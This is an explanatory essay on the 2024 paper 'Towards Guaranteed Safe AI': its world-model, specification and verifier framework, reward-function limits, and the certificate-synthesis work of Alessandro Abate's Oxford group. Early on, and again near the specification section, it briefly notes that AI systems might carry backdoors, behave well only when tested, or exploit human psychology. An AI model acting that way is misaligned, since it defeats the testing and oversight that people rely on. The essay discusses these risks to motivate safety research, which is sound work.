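# Alessandro Abate and the 2024 Paper "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI"

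## The paper, its definition of guaranteed safety, and Abate's recorded part

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) is a position paper in which 17 researchers argue that whoever builds a dangerous AI system should supply a bound on how likely it is to break its safety rules, backed by a mathematical argument that outsiders can check. They call systems that come with such a bound guaranteed safe AI, or GS AI. David Dalrymple, then a programme director at the British funding agency ARIA, and Joar Skalse, then a doctoral student at Oxford, led the drafting. Their co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on formal verification. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property, instead of testing samples of its behaviour.

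Skalse posted the first version to the preprint server arXiv on 10 May 2024, a revision a week later, and a third version on 8 July. Ben Goldhaber and Nora Ammann, the two co-authors who coordinated the project, described its origins in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?*. According to Goldhaber, Dalrymple, Bengio, the physicist Max Tegmark and others met at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and noticed that their separate research programmes were converging. A series of workshops followed. FAR.AI's page *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop* describes the position paper as the result of a meeting in Berkeley on 19 April 2024, although the first version was posted only three weeks later.

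### Why the authors want more than testing

If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance that it runs n times without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after a thousand runs without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the system fails less than about three times in a thousand. To say that it fails less than once in a million, they need about three million such runs. That much testing may be practical for a program that sorts photographs, but it is hopeless for a system whose first failure could be a catastrophe.

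Even this arithmetic is optimistic, because it assumes the test runs resemble the runs that will matter later. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Ammann gave two reasons to doubt that. A system might contain a backdoor, or might behave well because someone is testing it. A powerful system may also change the world so much after deployment that it faces situations no tester thought of. In either case, 3/n would no longer be a valid bound on the failure rate in those later runs.

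The authors' favourite comparison is with bridges. As Ammann retold it, about a quarter of bridges in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. A modern engineer can say that a particular bridge has less than a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing in the next ten years, so long as nobody loads it with more than three tons. (Ammann made up the exact figures to show the form of the statement.) Engineers got there by developing and testing a theory of loads and materials that let them calculate what a structure would bear, rather than by driving more carts over more bridges. The comparison shows what kind of statement the authors want, but it is weaker as evidence that such statements are possible for AI, since a bridge stays in place and does not react to being inspected.

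Engineers who certify risky computer systems have long held that testing on its own is insufficient for assurance. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) start from the same premise in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. This view still leaves a role for testing. Goldhaber called evaluations of AI models very valuable, and wanted theory added to them.

The abstract of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* goes further, announcing an argument that the approach is necessary and that the main alternatives are inadequate. Even if testing alone is not enough, it follows that we need GS AI only if nothing else could fill the gap, and that premise is much harder to defend. Ammann did not quite defend it in the interview, describing a model-based approach as one way to reach quantitative guarantees and saying, "I'm not sure it's the only way".

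### The definition

Definition 3.1 of the paper describes a GS AI system as one equipped with a quantitative safety guarantee that a world model, a safety specification and a verifier together produce. A robot carrying parcels across a warehouse with an open stairwell can illustrate these three terms.

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the robot's actions affect its surroundings, including whatever is uncertain, such as how often its wheels slip.
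- The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. Here it says that the robot never enters the stairwell.
- The *verifier* is a procedure that proves, or at least bounds, how far the robot meets the specification if the world model is right.

A world model is needed because the specification concerns outcomes, such as a fall down the stairs, while the robot's software outputs motor commands. Only a description of the floor, the wheels and the stairwell can connect the two. This description is separate from anything the robot may have learned about warehouses, and Ammann corrected the podcast's host on this point. The verifier could still work if the robot had no internal picture of the building, or had one that nobody could read.

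Appendix B states the same idea formally, with four objects. A policy π is the system's rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. A world model M returns, for a given course of events, a *set* of probability distributions over what may happen next. A specification S gives the policy and model together a score S(π, M) between 0 and 1. The verifier estimates that score.

The model uses a set of distributions, although a single one would be simpler, because a single one would force the modeller to say exactly how slippery the floor is. Suppose the robot's route takes it past the stairwell for two steps, and at each step it slips over the edge with a probability somewhere between 0.001 and 0.002. The true value is unknown, so the model keeps the whole range. If the score is the probability of a safe trip in the worst case the model allows, it is (1 − 0.002)², or about 0.996. In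 the best case the probability would be about 0.998, but the verifier cannot assume that case. It may prove "at least 0.99", which is true but a little loose, but it would be wrong to report 0.999. An engineer who wants a higher score can send the robot down the far aisle, where it never comes near the stairs, and the score rises to 1.

A score of 1 still does not mean that the robot is safe. If the model contains no forklifts and a forklift bumps the robot, the robot could fall down the stairs even though the proof is correct. Any guarantee of this kind has the form "if the world behaves as the model allows, then the specification holds with at least this probability", just as the promise about the bridge held only below three tons. One can widen the model to include forklifts, wet floors and careless staff, but this also makes the worst case worse, and with a wide enough model no useful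 policy scores well.

The definition also doesn't specify how high the number must be. A proof that the robot avoids the stairwell with probability 0.6 is a weak guarantee, but still a quantitative one. The abstract describes the guarantees as "high-assurance", and how much assurance is enough depends on how much harm a failure would cause and how much risk people will accept.

The three-part architecture was not new in 2024, as the authors acknowledge. People who verify aircraft controllers or computer chips have long worked with a model of the system, a property it should have, and a procedure that checks the model against the property. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* adds a common name for several research programmes and the demand that the most capable AI systems meet the same standard. Ammann described it as a paper about a family of approaches, whose authors bring different expertise and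 disagree about how to carry out the plan. Because of these differences, and because the architecture had long been common in Abate's field, it is risky to credit it to any one of the 17 authors, including Abate.

### Abate's work and stated views

Abate is Professor of Verification and Control at Oxford and deputy head of its computer science department. According to his own biographical page, *Alessandro Abate*, he trained as an electrical engineer in Padua, earned a doctorate in control theory at Berkeley in 2007, worked on systems biology at Stanford, and taught at Delft until 2013. At Oxford he leads OXCAV, the Oxford Control and Verification group.

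Abate is best known for studying stochastic hybrid systems. A heated room is an everyday example. It is hybrid because its temperature drifts continuously while the heater switches on and off, and stochastic because the weather adds chance. In 2006 Abate and colleagues published a paper on reachability analysis for such systems, which means calculating how likely a system is to enter a given set of states. OXCAV reports that the conference where the paper appeared gave it a "Test of Time" award in 2024. Applied to the warehouse robot, reachability analysis would calculate how likely the robot is to enter the stairwell, which is what a GS AI verifier has to determine. The 2006 paper addressed this kind of problem 18 years before the position paper.

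The group has since moved towards machine learning. It now verifies models it learns from data as well as models it builds from first principles, and it names "safe AI and assured autonomy" as its area. In *Alessandro Abate*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute, Abate described part of this work, a broad initiative on safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards. The institute is a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, and his co-author Tegmark is its president. The initiative's projects are meant to produce learning systems with certificates, mathematical objects whose existence implies a property such as safety and which are easier to check than to find.

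The institute had asked Abate why he cares about existential safety, meaning protection against AI that could end or permanently cripple humanity. He argued that engineers already have to assure safety in aeronautics, space and critical infrastructure, and that AI systems that interact with people now raise the same need. He wrote that it is "admittedly perhaps draconian to think of existential risks as we speak", but he thought engineers and computer scientists should be aware of how far the technology might reach.

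This is compatible with the paper, though in slight tension with it, since the paper insists that its approach is necessary and is written with highly autonomous, generally intelligent systems in mind. Someone can find talk of extinction premature and still hold that any system able to do serious harm should come with the sort of proof one would want for an autopilot. The statement is undated, so it may predate the paper and may not be his view today. Still, it is a reason not to read every strong sentence in a 17-author text as Abate's own opinion.

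### What the record assigns to him

The contributions section of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* lists two lead drafters (Dalrymple and Skalse), six core authors and nine contributing authors, one of whom is Abate. It does not attribute any passage, definition or argument to him. It traces the paper's origin partly to conversations among four people at the Bletchley summit, and Abate is not one of them.

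The GS AI paper's reference list includes nine works that Abate co-authored, which is a lot for someone in the third group of authors. Five of the nine are joint papers with Skalse, whose doctorate Abate supervised. The title page of Skalse's thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), and the University of Oxford's departmental page *Joar Skalse* both name Abate as supervisor. Skalse lists 15 works in the thesis, and Abate co-authored ten of them, including the GS AI paper.

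Skalse, one of the two people who led the drafting, was Abate's student at the time. Abate's ideas may have entered the paper through Skalse, but there are some reasons for caution in Skalse's thesis. Skalse lists the GS AI paper there under "noteworthy unpublished work" and thanks Dalrymple, Bengio, Tegmark and others as collaborators on research outside the core of the doctorate, so Abate's role as thesis supervisor did not make him supervisor of the paper. Skalse also belonged to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which funded the doctorate and brought together people worried about advanced AI, and could have formed views on the subject there as well as in Abate's group. The influence could also have run the other way, with Skalse bringing Abate onto the paper.

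The five joint papers also do not straightforwardly report Abate's own results. They belong to a line of work, much of it on reward functions, in which Skalse did most of the proving. Most of Skalse's thesis comes from five published papers, four of them co-authored by Abate. Skalse writes there that every theorem in the thesis is Skalse's alone, except for a group proved with another co-author, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, and that Abate supervised the research and commented on the writing. That declaration covers only the thesis, and a supervisor can shape a project heavily without proving any of its theorems. Still, it is fairer to call the joint papers research from Abate's group than research by Abate. People drafting a paper also tend to cite the work they know best, and Skalse knew these papers very well.

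The other four cited works are better evidence that research from Oxford reached the paper independently of Skalse's own publications. One of them, a 2019 article by Abate and six colleagues on automatically constructing provably safe digital controllers, is among the selected publications on his University of Oxford departmental profile, *Alessandro Abate*. The citation shows that at least one of the paper's 17 authors thought the article relevant, but not which one. Abate was not the only candidate, because his co-authors Sanjit Seshia and Clark Barrett also specialize in formal verification.

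Outsiders do connect him with the agenda. *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, includes Abate in a short list of names for the field, with Tegmark, Russell, Skalse and Steve Omohundro, another co-author. The compilers may have taken the names from the paper's title page. Abate's research record is a stronger reason for the association, since he was calculating the probability that a system stays safe, given a stated model, long before anyone called this guaranteed safe AI.

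## Safety specifications and the limits of reward functions

A proof that the warehouse robot stays out of the stairwell is useful only if people needed it to stay out. Someone has to choose the statement that the verifier checks, and for most of the harms people fear from AI, nobody yet knows how to write that statement. Research from Abate's group is most visible in this part of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. All five of the cited papers that he wrote with Skalse concern reward functions, the most popular way of giving a learning system a goal, and most of what they prove concerns the limitations of reward functions.

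### Eight levels of specification

The authors sort ways of obtaining a specification into eight levels, ordered by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

- Level 0: there is no specification.
- Level 1: human judges rate the system by intuition.
- Level 2: people write rules in ordinary language, and a black-box AI interprets them.
- Level 3: people write formal rules by hand for a few limited properties.
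- Level 4: the rules are in formal logic, but neural networks supply the meaning of some terms, such as "person".
- Level 5: an AI assembles the specification from parts, and people audit every part.
- Level 6: people write formal rules by hand for comprehensive safety properties, at great effort.
- Level 7: the specification encodes everything humans might want, in all contexts.

The levels are not ordered by feasibility. Level 3, which includes the stairwell rule, is routine for engineers who design controllers for drones and robots, while nobody is close to level 7. Level 4 seems a natural compromise for robots that work among people, but its guarantees can depend on how a network labels what the robot sees. A verifier might prove that the robot never strikes anything its network labels a person, but the robot could still strike a worker in a bulky coat if the network labels the worker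 a coat rack.

### A causal definition of harm

Unlike the stairwell rule, "Don't hurt anyone" doesn't name a place, but "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" sketches how one might formalise it in Appendix A. The sketch starts with a causal model, a set of variables that each have an equation for computing their value from the values of their causes. To find out what would have happened otherwise, one sets a variable by hand and recomputes the variables that depend on it. The sketch also gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, and adds a default utility that represents how things normally go.

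An event then causes harm if the actual outcome is worse than the default and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose the default has utility 0.8, and the robot drives on and bruises a worker's leg, an outcome with utility 0.4. Driving on caused harm, because 0.4 is below the default and the worker would have been fine if the robot had braked. If the robot instead passes a worker struggling with a heavy box, the worker ends up at 0.8 but would have been at 0.9 with help. The robot has done no harm, because 0.8 is not below the default.

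That verdict seems right, but it depends on the default. If someone sets the default at 0.85 because warehouse robots usually help, the same action counts as harming the worker. The definition takes the default and the utilities as given. It also combines all the consequences into one outcome with one utility, so if the robot can spare one worker only by hurting another, someone must already have decided how to weigh the harm to one against the harm to the other.

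"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" acknowledges that this sketch also simplifies the notion of cause. If two robots ram a shelf together and either alone would have toppled it, the shelf would still have fallen if one had braked, so under the simple test neither robot counts as a cause. The paper offers the definition only as a starting point, and describes using it in a complex world model as "to put it mildly, a challenge".

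### What a reward function cannot express

A reward function gives each step a numerical score, and developers train a learning system to maximise the total. They usually also choose a discount factor γ, a little below 1, and multiply the reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, so that later rewards count for less.

The authors accept bounded rewards as a special case of specifications, but exclude unbounded ones. They want it to be possible to satisfy a specification completely, so that there is nothing left to optimise. A robot that earns a point per parcel always has a reason to move one more parcel, perhaps by cutting a corner near the stairs. A robot that must avoid the stairwell with probability at least 0.99 can meet the requirement and be done. (The threshold matters here as much as the bound. A robot that must push a bounded score as close to 1 as it can might go on taking precautions forever.)

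"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" also argues that reward functions are not expressive enough. A discounted reward captures even the stairwell rule poorly. If the penalty for a fall is 1 point and the discount factor γ is 0.99, a fall at step 100 lowers the score by only about 0.37 points. A robot that falls late therefore scores better than one that falls early, although both have broken the rule.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out how far this problem extends. They considered Markovian rewards, which here means single numbers that depend only on the current state and action. They counted a reward as expressing a task if it ranks all policies in the same order as the task does.

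Suppose the robot serves two loading bays, and each trip brings one parcel to bay A or bay B. A delivery to A scores (1, 0) and a delivery to B scores (0, 1), where the two numbers are the points for A and B. The manager wants the worse-served bay to get as much as possible. If the robot chooses bay A with probability p on every trip and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the discounted weights of all the trips add up to 100, so the expected totals are 100p for bay A and 100(1 − p) for bay B. The smaller total is largest when p is ½, which gives each bay an expected 50 points.

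A single reward that gives u for a parcel to bay A and v for a parcel to bay B cannot guarantee the same behaviour. The expected total is 100(up + v(1 − p)), a straight line in p, so no choice of u and v puts the peak in the middle. If u is larger, the best policy is always to serve A, and if v is larger, always to serve B. If they are equal, the line is flat, and a robot that never serves bay B scores as well as one that shares evenly.

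This matches general theorems proved by Skalse and Abate. If a single reward reproduces a ranking based on several rewards, then some weighted sum of those rewards does too. So no single reward captures the aim of maximising the smallest total, unless the same total is smallest under every policy. That exception does not apply in the example, because which bay does worse depends on p. Skalse and Abate also prove that, apart from degenerate cases, no single reward captures either of two aims that closely resemble safety rules: putting safety first, with speed only as a tie-breaker, and going as fast as possible, provided safety reaches a threshold.

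How much this matters depends on whether the reward must rank every policy correctly or only put one first. If an engineer only needs one particular policy to rank first, and that policy never randomises or uses memory, some reward will always achieve this. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank mediocre policies correctly. In the loading bay example, the manager cannot meet even the weaker requirement, because no Markovian reward makes an even mixture the *only* best policy. The manager could solve this by adding a running count of deliveries to the robot's state and rewarding only parcels delivered to whichever bay is behind, but this enlarges the set of states, which the theorem holds fixed.

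Caution about gambles is also hard to express. Given a choice between a certain 5 points and a coin flip between 11 and 0, a system that maximises expected reward takes the coin flip, which is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model caution by applying a concave function, such as the square root, to the payoff. The certain 5 points are then worth √5 (about 2.24), more than the coin flip's average of half of √11 (about 1.66). But Skalse and Abate prove that when γ is at least 0.5, no Markovian reward has totals equal to the square root of another reward's totals across all conceivable courses of events. An engineer who knows the environment in detail can sometimes get around this, because many of those courses of events will be impossible there.

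The last class in their study is what they call modal tasks, such as "always be *able* to return to the start", which concern what the robot could do, whether or not it ever does it. In any one known environment, some ordinary reward gives the right ranking, but no single reward works in every environment. Skalse and Abate consider it little help that a reward exists for each known environment, since working it out takes a detailed model of the environment, which reinforcement learning is not supposed to need. That objection is weaker for GS AI, which requires a world model anyway. It regains some force if the model leaves the environment partly unspecified, because one reward may then have to work in many possible environments.

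The position paper favors writing specifications in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time such as "never enter this region". This helps, but the choice of logic matters. Linear temporal logic describes only what actually happens, so it can't express "able to return" either, whereas branching-time logics can. The formal definition of GS AI is more permissive than any of these logics, since it allows any score between 0 and 1 that depends on the policy and the world model, such as the smaller of the two bays' totals divided by 50.

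### Learning the specification from people

Inverse reinforcement learning attempts to infer a person's reward function from their behaviour, which may help when people cannot write down what they want. It needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how preferences turn into actions. One common assumption is that people act optimally. Another, Boltzmann rationality, is that people choose better actions more often, so they make serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

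In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, including Abate and Russell (2022), showed that many reward functions fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data and a correct behavioural model. Suppose a person steers a cart past the stairs, where it slips and falls one time in ten. One candidate reward function gives 1 for staying on the floor and −9 for falling, while another gives −1 for staying and 9 for falling. Both average to 0, so the person would behave identically under either, and no amount of observation can distinguish the two functions.

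Confusing the two rewards is harmless while the slip rate stays at one in ten, because both rank all policies the same way. But on a wet floor where the robot slips half the time, the first reward averages −4 for that step and the second averages +4, so a robot with the wrong reward would seek out the stairs. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which the learned reward can be almost anything wherever the new environment differs from the old one. The result depends on letting the reward vary with where the step ends up. If the learner could assume that a fall is equally bad everywhere, then watching the person in places with different slip rates could show which reward is right.

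Real people don't fit any of the standard behavioural models exactly, so in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked how wrong the model can be before an algorithm fails to infer the right reward from behaviour. An algorithm that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates no error in that assumption. One that assumes Boltzmann rationality still finds a reward with the right optimal policies if the person sometimes takes every action but always takes the best ones most often. Neither kind of algorithm tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of how actions change the world. These results require the learned reward to have exactly the right optimal policies, and Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount factor would presumably give a nearly correct result.

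Checking that requires a measure of how far apart two rewards are. Comparing them number by number doesn't work, because doubling every reward changes the numbers without changing how policies are ranked. Two tiny rewards with opposite signs are also numerically close, but they rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) solved this in *STARC* with a family of distance measures. To calculate a distance, they remove the differences between rewards that never affect the ranking of policies, scale what remains to a standard size, and measure how far apart the results are. They prove that this distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst possible loss from optimising one reward when the other is the true one.

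In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a slightly wrong assumption can produce a large error in the inferred reward. They use a version of this measure that runs from 0, for identical rankings, to 1, for opposite ones. If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, however small, no bound below 0.5 on the error holds for all rewards.

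Suppose, for example, that the person's discount factor is 0.991 and the algorithm assumes 0.990. For any function Φ over states, we can add 0.990·Φ(next state) − Φ(present state) to the reward at each step. Under the assumed factor, these additions cancel over any sequence of states, apart from a fixed amount at the start, so they don't affect behaviour and the algorithm cannot rule them out. Under the true factor, each step leaves a remainder of −0.001·Φ(next state). If Φ reaches a million in some states, the remainder there is −1,000, which is far larger in size than a genuine reward with values around 1.

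Skalse and Abate prove a matching result for errors in the model of how actions change the world, and show that small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging. These are worst cases. A learner might avoid them by excluding such lopsided rewards, but only if it doesn't also exclude the person's real preferences. The theorems show that it is very hard to *guarantee* that a learned reward is right, as GS AI would require, though they don't imply that learned rewards usually go wrong. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" accepts this and says that reward learning needs much more work before it can be a reliable source of specifications.

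### Can anyone specify harm?

All this is an argument against rewards, but it doesn't make a case for logic. The loading-bay aim can be written in one line because anybody can count parcels. If we replace "parcels" with "harm", the line is just as short, but nobody knows how to evaluate it. Temporal logic is a way to combine basic statements such as "the robot is in the stairwell", but it doesn't help us decide when "a person has been harmed" is true.

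"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" discusses the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. This requirement is hard to specify because whether advice is harmful can depend on many different facts about the world. Requiring only that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful would mean reading beliefs out of a neural network. Using something measurable as a stand-in for harm could fail because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once somebody optimises for it.

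"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that it is often easier to specify a whole system than its parts. For example, no one can define correct object recognition for every image a car's camera might take, but "the car does not hit anything" is manageable. AI systems could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two candidates give different results. The paper also argues that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should do, so the difficulty of writing one is not unique to its approach. That is true, but I would give this point little weight, because a flawed specification does the most harm when people rely on a proof and may stop looking for the failures that the specification left out.

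Ammann has presented GS AI as a way to use systems so capable that talking to them directly may be unsafe, partly because they might exploit human psychology. In an online discussion of that claim, a critic raised a harder example than the stairwell, asking how anyone would write the specification "does not exploit human psychology", let alone model the psychology well enough to verify it.

Ammann thinks natural language is too open a domain for formal safety rules, so the approach is a poor fit for chatbots but a better one for electrical grids, supply chains and similar engineering problems. There the specification can list the conditions the system must avoid without defining human welfare. To limit manipulation, Ammann would restrict what the AI can communicate. If a problem has exactly one correct solution, and the AI must prove both that its answer is correct and that no other answer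 is, it can only give that answer or decline, which leaves very little room to manipulate anyone.

This is a good reply for problems of that kind, and it doesn't require specifying anything about psychology. The critic had anticipated it, though, and asked how much economically valuable work consists of such problems. Scheduling a power grid might be one, if the engineers state the objective precisely enough. Advising a patient and negotiating a contract are not, and people already want AI for both.

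## Verifiers and the certificate methods of Abate's Oxford group

Once engineers have a world model and a specification for the warehouse robot, the verifier has to check that the robot meets the specification in that model. Verification is the part of GS AI closest to Abate's field, and the four cited works he wrote without Skalse all relate to it.

### Eleven levels of verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks verifiers by the strength of the guarantee they give:

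- Level 0: there is no quantitative guarantee.
- Level 1: people test the system ad hoc.
- Level 2: they use a standard set of tests, so that outsiders can compare systems.
- Level 3: they fill test templates with random details to cover more situations.
- Level 4: an automated tool attacks the system, choosing new inputs in the light of earlier responses.
- Level 5: the tool also watches the system's internal states and tries to trigger new ones.
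- Level 6: the testing would cover every possible input if it ran forever.
- Level 7: the testing has the same eventual coverage, but starts where failures seem likeliest.
- Level 8: the tool can also calculate, after a finite run, how much it has left uncovered.
- Level 9: the verifier proves an upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero.
- Level 10: the proof is also short enough for people to read and check.

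"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" calls for level 8 or above, because only those levels give a user a valid number when the verifier stops. A level 7 tool that has run for a month may have covered nearly everything or almost nothing, and its users can't tell which. Definition 3.1 is less strict because it accepts an "asymptotic guarantee", so a system could meet the definition with a verifier that is too weak by the paper's own account.

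"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" does not require level 10 for formal proofs. Finding a proof can be very hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one, so people only need to understand that program.

### A bound from a single function

One way to reach level 9 is to find a certificate. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (Abate, Edwards and colleagues, 2023) uses a function V that gives every state a non-negative number. If V is at least 1 on every unsafe state and, from any other state, its average value after one step is no higher than its current value, then the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the value of V at the start. Mathematicians call a quantity that never rises on average a supermartingale.

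This works because of how V behaves on average over a huge number of runs. If each run is frozen when it reaches an unsafe state, the average of V never rises from its starting value. Runs that end up unsafe, if they are a fraction p of the total, contribute at least p to the average, and the other runs contribute at least zero. So p cannot exceed the starting value.

For example, suppose a walker starts at position 2 and moves up one position with probability 0.4 or down one with probability 0.6. The walker stops for good at 0, and position 10 is unsafe. One choice of V is V(x) = 1.5^(x−10), which equals 1 at position 10. A step up multiplies V by 1.5 and a step down divides it by 1.5, so the average after one step is (0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 / 1.5) times V, which equals V. Both conditions hold, and V(2) = 1.5^(−8), so the chance of ever reaching 10 is at most 3.9%.

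The exact risk is 2.2%. The bound is higher because V is still about 0.017 at position 0, where the walker is safe forever. Subtracting that amount from V everywhere and rescaling so that V(10) is 1 again gives the exact answer. A cruder choice, V(x) = x/10, also satisfies both conditions but shows only that the risk is at most 20%. All three functions give true bounds, so the difficulty is finding one that gives a useful bound.

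### Letting a network guess and a solver check

Older methods search for V among straight-line functions or polynomials. Abate and colleagues use a small neural network instead, whose neurons each contribute a function that is flat on one side and rises in a straight line on the other. Their sum can bend in several places, so it can follow a curve more closely than a single line can. They find the network by counterexample-guided synthesis, a loop between a learner that guesses and a solver that checks:

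1. The learner samples some states and trains the network on them. The training penalises unsafe states where V is below 1, other states where V rises on average, and high values of V at the start.
2. The solver searches the *whole* state space for a state that breaks either condition, or a starting state where V exceeds the proposed bound.
3. If the solver finds such a state, the learner adds it to the sample and trains again.
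4. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the network is a valid certificate and the bound holds.

Suppose the learner has sampled the walker's positions 0, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 10. It proposes a V that is zero up to position 5 and then rises in a straight line to 1 at position 10. Both conditions hold at all six positions, and since V(2) is 0, the candidate would put the walker's risk at zero. But the solver finds a violation at position 5, where V is 0 and its average after one step is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Once position 5 is in the sample, the learner might propose a V that rises by 0.08 per position up to 5 and by 0.12 per position after that. This V meets both conditions everywhere and certifies a risk of at most 16%. Adding more bends to V can lower the bound to the exact risk of 2.2%.

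A program could try all 11 of the walker's positions, but a robot whose position varies continuously has infinitely many. The loop therefore uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula about numbers has any solution. The loop gives the solver the formula "some state breaks a condition", and if the solver proves that this has no solution, the certificate holds for every state.

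The method does not require trusting the learner. In one version, the learner estimates the average next value of V by simulating a few steps. An error in this estimate can waste time but cannot produce a false certificate, because the solver works with the exact average.

### How large the certified systems are

Abate and colleagues tested the method on 17 small programs that model robots moving near hazards or software running on unreliable hardware. The networks had between one and four neurons. Training took from 3 to 169 seconds on average, and checking took from 1 to 85. In one program, a robot travels along a road beside a cliff. The best straight-line certificate bounded the risk of a fall at 45%, while the neural certificates lowered the bound to about 6%. Four programs had no straight-line certificate. On the seven simplest, the older method gave slightly tighter bounds and took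 less than half a second.

A valid bound can still be very loose. In the program repulse100, a robot starts at position 10 and moves up by 1 or down by 2 with equal probability. It is safe once it gets below 0 and in danger above 100. The neural certificate bounds the danger at about 2.7%, compared with 9.9% for a straight line. But the function 1.618^(x−100) also satisfies both conditions, so the true risk is less than one in a billion billion. The certificate has only three neurons, which cannot fit a curve that steep. An engineer who has to show that the risk is below one in a million could not use the 2.7% bound.

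Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models via Certificate Synthesis*, apply the same loop to systems that change continuously and without randomness. To prove safety, they look for a barrier certificate, a function that is zero or negative wherever the system may start, positive on every unsafe state, and falling as the system runs whenever it equals zero. The system can't reach an unsafe state because the function's value would have to rise through zero on the way, which the last condition rules out. Other certificates in the framework prove that a system reaches a goal or stays near it, and the software can train a controller alongside its certificate.

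They report results on 26 benchmarks. Most have two or three state variables, and the largest has eight. The networks have 4 to 16 neurons in each layer. The average time for a successful run ranged from 0.16 to 52 seconds across the benchmarks, and the slowest single run took nearly five minutes. The software succeeded in at least nine of ten attempts on most benchmarks, but in only seven on the one with eight variables. A failed attempt doesn't settle whether a system is safe, because the software can fail to find a certificate for a safe system.

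Checking is the bottleneck for larger systems. Edwards and colleagues note that training scales well to many variables, while solvers for nonlinear arithmetic generally do not. A simple checker that splits each variable's range into ten intervals has to examine 1,000 cells for three variables, 100 million for eight, and 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred. Actual solvers are much more efficient than this, but they cannot avoid exponential growth in general. *Fossil 2.0* (2023), which presents the group's software for this work, lists better scalability and support for random systems as goals for future versions.

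### Digital controllers and logic-guided learning

A controller that is safe under exact arithmetic can fail on a chip, because the chip rounds numbers. *Automated formal synthesis of provably safe digital controllers for continuous plants* (Abate, Bessa and colleagues, 2019) includes this rounding in the proof. Its method searches for the controller itself in a loop, starting with one that stabilises the machine and is safe from a single starting state for a limited time. It then checks the corners of the box of allowed starting states. Because the machine's model is linear, safety from every corner implies safety from every point inside. Further checks account for rounding errors in the model and extend the result to unlimited time.

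The article reports 19 case studies, including a cruise control, a helicopter and a satellite, with one to five continuous variables each. The median time was 16 to 18 seconds, depending on which of two formats the chip uses to represent numbers. With one format, two of the cases were not solved within the five-hour limit. The article omits other cases that could not be solved in either format.

In *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019) use software to turn a rule written in temporal logic into a reward. If the warehouse robot must keep visiting both loading bays and never enter the stairwell, the software translates this rule into an automaton, a small machine that records which visits are still due. The robot learns from its position and the automaton's state, and earns a reward each time it makes a visit that is due. Like the running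 count of deliveries, the automaton gets around the limits of simple rewards by adding memory to the state.

Hasanbeig and colleagues prove that if the number of states is finite, learning converges to a policy with the highest possible probability of satisfying the rule. The software also estimates that probability during learning. But convergence may take unlimited experience, so this guarantee is closer to level 6 than to level 9. When the robot's position varies continuously, they offer experiments instead of a proof.

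*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives each of these four works only part of a sentence. It cites the neural supermartingales in its discussion of verifiers, as an example of how ideas from program synthesis can help train AI components with guarantees. The barrier certificates and the digital controllers appear in a survey of related work. The logic-guided method appears near the definition of GS AI, in a list of "model-based" algorithms with guarantees, although Hasanbeig and colleagues call it model-free. "Model-based" may refer to the probability estimate, for which the software counts how often each action leads to each state. The paper does not mention that Abate's group already had a working level 9 verifier for very small systems.

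### SAINT and certificates for temporal logic

Abate's certificates have since become part of a funded programme to build GS AI. According to the University of Oxford's *ARIA-funded research projects set to facilitate advancements in AI*, ARIA awarded £234,000 to SAINT ("Safe AI ageNTs"), a project led by Abate that builds on certificate synthesis. The money comes from Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme whose original thesis Dalrymple wrote. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* places SAINT in the theory strand, which is meant to produce a common mathematical language for world models, specifications, neural network controllers and proof certificates. ARIA has since changed the programme's direction, but it lists SAINT as active.

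It also lists "Supermartingale Certificates for Temporal Logic", a project led by Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham, who worked with Abate on the neural supermartingales. The supermartingale rule described above only covers statements of the form "never reach this state". Certificates for richer rules, such as "always eventually return to the charger", have to combine evidence of avoidance with evidence of progress. As an example of progress, if the walker had no unsafe position above it, its position would fall by an average of 0.2 per step, which proves that it would take ten steps on average to get from 2 to 0.

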